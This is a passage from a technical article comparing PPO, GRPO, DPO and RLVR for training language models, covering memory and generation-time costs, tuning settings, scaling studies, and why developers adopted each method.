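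Some people use "GRPO" loosely for any method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares them with their average. Closed developers are more likely to use GRPO in this sense than in the strict one, but that is still a guess. The loose sense also covers algorithms that differ in their clipping, normalisation and KL penalty, and DeepSeek's successors found that these details can determine whether training succeeds. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that OpenAI used PPO for GPT-4 at launch, Anthropic used it in its 2022 research, and both companies now train with large-scale reinforcement learning whose optimiser they have not clearly identified.

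## Engineering cost and measured quality as explanations

When developers explain their choice of algorithm, they usually say it saves resources, produces better models, or both. Readers can check much of the claim about resources using arithmetic and published timings. The claim about quality is harder to check, partly because methods that use fewer resources tend to get more tuning.

### Memory for a 70-billion-parameter model

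Most developers train with the Adam optimiser or a close relative, and do most of the arithmetic with 2-byte numbers. Each trained parameter then takes up 16 bytes:

- 2 bytes for the weight itself
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight, so that tiny updates do not disappear in rounding
- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

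A frozen model needs only the 2-byte weight. At 70 billion parameters, a trained model therefore takes up 1,120 GB and a frozen one 140 GB. If every model in the training loop is the same size, the totals are:

| Method | Trained | Frozen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 2,520 GB |
| GRPO with a learned reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 1,400 GB |
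| GRPO with a rule-based reward | Policy | Reference model | 1,260 GB |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 1,260 GB |
| GRPO with a rule-based reward and no reference model | Policy | None | 1,120 GB |

PPO would need at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, compared with 16 for DPO and 14 for the leanest version of GRPO. In *Lecture 4* of his course on RLHF, Lambert counts only the weights, which take up 14 GB for each of PPO's four models at 7 billion parameters. By that count, the critic accounts for a quarter of the total. Including gradients and optimiser data raises its share to 44%, and removing it then saves eight times as much memory as removing the reference model.

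GRPO roughly halves PPO's memory only if PPO's critic is as large as the policy. With a critic and reward model of 6 billion parameters each, the size OpenAI used for InstructGPT, PPO for a 70-billion-parameter policy needs 1,368 GB, slightly less than GRPO with a full-sized reward model. Some implementations use even less memory by letting the critic share most of the policy's network. DPO's total also falls, to 1,120 GB, if the developer computes the reference model's probabilities in advance.

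The table leaves out activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients. It also leaves out the memory used by the software that generates answers, which often keeps its own copy of the policy's weights (another 140 GB) and a cache of earlier calculations for every token. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, the cache takes about 0.33 MB per token, so 512 unfinished answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 1,700 GB, more than the critic does. Generating fewer answers at once reduces the cache but takes longer.

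### Time spent on generation

DPO trains on stored answers and generates none during its updates. Someone has to produce those answers first, but a developer needs only two per prompt and can reuse them in every run. GRPO needs a new group of answers each time it uses a prompt. DeepSeek generated about 5.3 million answers when it trained R1-Zero with GRPO.

In published measurements, generation takes between half and more than nine tenths of the time for one training step, depending largely on answer length. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91% for a maths model and 84% for a coding model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more. *Taming the Long-Tail* (2025) reports about 85% and describes a 32-billion-parameter model that took 11 days on 128 GPUs to train for 385 steps, or about 41 minutes per step. *RollPacker* (2025) measured runs where most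 answers were much shorter, and reports about 70% of the time for generation, 21% to 23% for training, and the rest for computing rewards.

More recent figures are somewhat lower. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and *SRT* (2026) measured 65% across four algorithms on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports 49% on a workload with short answers and 58% with long reasoning. Most of these papers propose ways to speed up generation, so their authors had some incentive to choose workloads where it dominates. Still, generation was the largest part of the step in all of them.

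A few very long answers account for much of the generation time, because in the simplest setup the model can't be updated until every answer is finished. In one of *EfficientRollout*'s tests, 99% of the answers were finished within 30 seconds, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds. The last 1% therefore took up about two thirds of the generation time, during which most of the hardware was nearly idle.

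GRPO probably saves much less time than memory. Suppose generation takes 70% of a GRPO step and training takes 22%. Adding a critic as large as the policy would roughly double the training work and make the step about 22% longer. If generation takes 91%, the step would become at most about 9% longer. Developers may save more time indirectly, by using the freed memory to generate more answers at once.

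The gap between DPO and online training is far wider. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives the GPU-hours for every stage of Olmo 3. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO took 661 GPU-hours and RLVR took 95,900, or 145 times as many. Generating answers took 68,500 of the RLVR hours. The training GPUs used the other 27,400, but spent about 75% of that time waiting for answers. For the version that answers without long reasoning, RLVR took only about seven times as many GPU-hours as DPO (5,706 against 775). Both versions used RLVR at the same model size, so the difference comes mainly from longer answers and more training steps.

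The 661 hours exclude generating the answers for DPO's pairs. Morrison and colleagues count data generation separately, at about 4.9 million hours on a less powerful type of chip, and do not divide that figure between SFT, DPO and the selection of prompts for RLVR. DPO's true total must be well above 661 hours, though most of the data could be generated before training and reused in many runs.

GRPO's need for groups of answers can also offset part of what it saves by dropping the critic. In *Group Policy Gradient*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) replaced PPO's critic with group averages on simulated control tasks. On a spacecraft-landing task with four simulations running in parallel, PPO scored 118 and the group method scored 74. With 128 simulations, PPO scored 201 and the group method scored 257. These were small networks rather than language models, but the trade-off is similar because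 a group average becomes a reliable baseline only with enough samples.

However, PPO may also benefit from many answers per prompt. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that on hard problems, PPO did better with larger groups of answers per prompt for the same total number of answers, although the experiment did not retune PPO's settings. If this holds generally, developers would want large groups whichever algorithm they used, so GRPO's groups would add little computation compared with PPO.

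### Settings and parts that can fail

Lambert lists seven settings for PPO: the clipping threshold, λ, the weight of the critic's loss, β, the number of passes over each batch, the learning rate and the batch size. Trying every combination of three values for each would require 2,187 runs, so teams have to take most settings from experience or another team's recipe. The critic also needs a good starting point, as ByteDance found with VAPO.

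Some programming mistakes, such as attaching the reward to the wrong token or including the prompt in the loss, don't stop the run but make the model learn the wrong thing. GRPO removes the critic, its loss, its initialisation and λ, but many such mistakes remain possible. It also introduces a new one, because the code can divide by zero when all the rewards in a group are equal. Like PPO, GRPO depends on separate software for generation and training, which can assign different probabilities to the same token, as MiniMax found when the reward did not rise.

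DPO also needs less compute, which lets a team run more experiments. According to Morrison and colleagues' figures, the Allen Institute used about 34 GPU-hours on development for every GPU-hour in Olmo 3's final DPO runs, compared with about 11 for reinforcement learning. Including development, reinforcement learning still used 1.4 million GPU-hours in total, against 67,000 for DPO. DPO's extra tuning makes it difficult to separate compute savings from quality in any developer's account of why it chose a method.

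### How much the loss matters at scale

Most comparisons of losses stop after a short run, when a method that learns quickly can look better than one that would eventually overtake it. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on separating the two. In work done largely at Meta, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems, measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the same dataset, and fitted a curve to the results:

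R(C) = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used, R_0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model makes half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. For the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, A was 0.61, C_mid about 2,500 GPU-hours and B 1.92. On this curve, the model makes 90% of its gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. A better method can raise the ceiling or approach the same ceiling with less compute.

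In early tests, the choice of loss appeared to matter a lot. Replacing DAPO's loss with GSPO's or CISPO's raised the performance ceiling by a wide margin. Using higher precision in the model's output layer, a purely numerical change, also raised it substantially, from 0.52 to 0.61.

Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Every version now reached a ceiling within about 0.02 of the others, which is the margin of error they estimated from three identical runs. Going back to DAPO's loss mainly slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77. If the midpoint stayed the same, the model would need about 16% more compute to reach 90% of its total gain.

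Changes outside the loss raised the ceiling more. Allowing answers of up to 32,000 tokens raised it to 0.645, as did increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 answers. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, reached 0.71 and surpassed the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

The choice of loss function still affected how easily training could go wrong. DAPO's performance ceiling depended on its upper clipping limit, while CISPO gave nearly the same results with limits of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO was less sensitive to its limits than DAPO, but several of its runs collapsed, and on Scout, returning to an earlier checkpoint did not help. These collapses are surprising because Alibaba had introduced GSPO partly to stabilise mixture-of-experts models.

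The study covers only online losses without a critic, so its results cannot be used to rank PPO or DPO. It also focuses on maths and tests models mainly on problems similar to the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using GRPO throughout and varying the model and the data. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one became better and the other worse.

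Adding 5,000 coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding. Training with and without these problems also had opposite effects on the share of CodeContests problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts, raising it in one case and lowering it in the other. Cheng and colleagues also fitted scaling curves and found that the curves' accuracy depended on the training data and the type of task. Khatri and colleagues' regular curves for maths may therefore be a poor guide to a recipe that covers many subjects.

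In these experiments, the data and the base model could determine whether a score rose or fell. When the rest of the recipe was sound, the loss function mostly determined how fast the score rose. Small differences between GRPO's successors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between released models. These results are less relevant to the choice between offline and online training, which changes the data as well as the loss.

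### Testing the explanations against the record

If cost drove the choices, developers would move to methods that need less computing or engineering work, and stay with them. The spread of DPO fits this pattern well. The Tülu 2 team chose DPO for its simplicity before comparing it with PPO, Meta gave lower compute as one of its two reasons for using it in Llama 3, and the Tülu 3 team considered it more economical. GRPO's removal of the critic and Mistral's decision to drop the reference model also fit.

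Cost alone cannot explain why developers returned to online training within months of Llama 3. For Olmo 3's reasoning model, the Allen Institute already had a DPO checkpoint and then spent 145 times as many GPU-hours on RLVR. Morrison and colleagues justify this by reporting that RLVR scored 8 to 13 points higher than DPO on instruction following and 5 to 6 points higher on complex reasoning. Cost per point gained could still explain the return, but that explanation would be partly about quality.

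If quality explained developers' choices, they would test the methods first and then adopt whichever did better. RLVR in Olmo 3 fits this explanation well, because the Allen Institute could measure what each stage added. ByteDance's VAPO also fits, since the company kept the critic despite the extra computation it requires and reported better scores with it. The timing of DPO's adoption fits poorly. Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Mixtral Instruct all appeared in 2023, before the controlled comparisons, and two of those comparisons then slightly favoured PPO. The Allen Institute had helped run one of them and still chose DPO for Tülu 3's preference stage.

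The timing of GRPO's adoption also fits poorly with measured quality as the explanation. GRPO spread through 2025, but DeepSeek's comparison with PPO appeared in the fuller R1 report of January 2026, where well-tuned PPO came close to GRPO. Published measurements cannot explain choices made before they appeared, but developers may have had better evidence in private, as Meta said it did for DPO.

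Verifiable rewards better explain the return to online training. Checkers take little compute to run and are harder to exploit than reward models, which makes long training runs worthwhile. If this explanation is right, online methods should spread first on tasks with checkable answers, while DPO remains in use for matters of taste. Tülu 3 followed this pattern in November 2024, using DPO for preferences and PPO for maths and precise instructions. The same team made both choices with the same resources, so this is stronger evidence than a comparison between companies.

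Alibaba did nearly the opposite a month later, using DPO for Qwen2.5's checkable tasks and GRPO with a learned reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek had also used a learned reward model when it introduced GRPO in February 2024. Meta had tests for code when it trained Llama 3, but used them to select SFT examples. Having a checker was therefore not enough to make a developer choose online training. The results OpenAI reported for o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek for R1 four months later, probably also mattered, because they showed how much long training runs could improve a model.

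Verifiable rewards also do not determine which online algorithm a developer uses. The Allen Institute kept the same kind of reward when it replaced PPO with GRPO in Tülu 3.1. That switch is easier to explain by GRPO's lower cost, since it needs no critic, and by the small amount of new code involved. Chen and colleagues built their group method by changing only the advantage estimation in an existing PPO program. Moving from DPO to GRPO is much harder because the developer first needs a system for generating answers during training.

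If teams were instead imitating one another, they would copy settings as well as algorithms, give few reasons of their own, and adopt a method soon after a successful release with usable code. Meta's PPO settings for Llama 2 largely matched InstructGPT's, and the Tülu 2 team reused Zephyr's recipe. Khatri and colleagues included DAPO's clipping in their starting recipe partly because of its "widespread adoption". They also point out that reports such as those on Magistral and Kimi k1.5 lack extensive experiments showing why their design choices are better than the alternatives. This criticism is a little unfair to Mistral, which tested several of its changes, but it applies to many training reports.

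Ready-made software also makes copying easier. Cheng and colleagues ran GRPO with verl, an openly available training library, so they did not have to write their own system. Teams with less engineering capacity have good reason to choose an algorithm that these libraries already include, regardless of the evidence on its quality. But matching settings are only circumstantial evidence of imitation, because two teams can arrive at the same values independently.

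Imitation also only partly explains the timing of GRPO's spread. DeepSeek published the formula and its main settings in February 2024, but most of the models built on GRPO came after R1, almost a year later. Other developers seem to have adopted GRPO because R1 had succeeded, rather than because the method was available. ByteDance, MiniMax and Alibaba all changed the algorithm when their own runs went badly. Published settings did not always work on other models, either. Alibaba's clipping limits for GSPO worked poorly on Khatri and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, which needed limits about ten times as wide.
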